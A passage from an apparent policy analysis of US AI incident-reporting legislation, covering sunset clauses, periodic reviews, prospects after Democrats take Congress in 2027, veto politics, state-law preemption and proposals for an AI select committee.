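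Congress should be careful about putting an expiry date on reporting. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed for about six weeks in the fall of 2025. Few lawmakers objected to its purpose, but Roll Call reports that political objections to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped hold up a long-term renewal.

The 2026 texts rely more on reviews. The June draft would have had CAISI's director recommend updates to key definitions every year from 2028. Under the July bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's summary, Congress's audit office would recommend ways to keep verifiers independent of AI companies, and Congress would get a report on the emergency power every six months. None of these reviews would have to assess whether the government could have stopped a recent incident. A better review would assess this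 every two years and identify any missing powers and any duties that developers could safely drop.

Congress often ignores recommendations, but it can make them harder to ignore. From 1988 to 2005, it used commissions to choose which military bases to close. Each commission's list took effect unless Congress rejected the whole list, which it never did. Lawmakers are unlikely to let an AI office's proposals become law by default, but they could promise to vote on them within, say, 120 days. Either chamber could later change its own rules to avoid the vote.

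### Prospects in the Congress that begins in January 2027

Democrats won the November elections and will control both chambers from January. They plan bills that would require independent testing of advanced AI and clarify when companies are liable for harm, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Trahan's office says she will push for outside experts to judge leading models against safety standards, which would be stricter regulation than a monitoring office. Chuck Schumer, the expected Senate majority leader, named a different priority, which is to protect consumers from the electricity costs of data centers.

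Most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate and then the President's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Some Republicans are willing to regulate, including Sen. Josh Hawley, who spent September pressing for a vote on his and Sen. Richard Blumenthal's testing bill. But there is little sign that enough Republicans would vote to override a Trump veto. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the new Congress to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but says it could produce a federal standard.

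A broad mandatory law therefore looks unlikely in 2027 without another serious incident. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, is more optimistic. He told Reuters that a crisis could overcome the President's opposition, and that Democrats could try to put AI rules into bills that Congress must pass every year.

The second route suits a minimal law. The AI Incident Reporting Act is short, has a Republican author and would not restrict any model, so it would fit into the annual defense policy bill much more easily than the FRONTIER Act. But the White House could use the same bill to demand preemption of state AI laws. Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the defense bill in late 2025 and failed. If they tried again, Democrats might be offered a reporting office in exchange for giving up state laws, and advocates of stronger rules would have good reason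 to refuse that trade.

Several proposals would give AI its own committee. Solender reports that Rep. Ted Lieu has privately suggested a bipartisan one in the House. A senator has proposed another, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) argues for a joint House-Senate committee. Such a committee could end disputes like the one that slowed the FRONTIER Act, but only if it had the power to send bills to the floor. Many select committees can only investigate and recommend, and the standing committees would be reluctant to give up their jurisdiction over AI.
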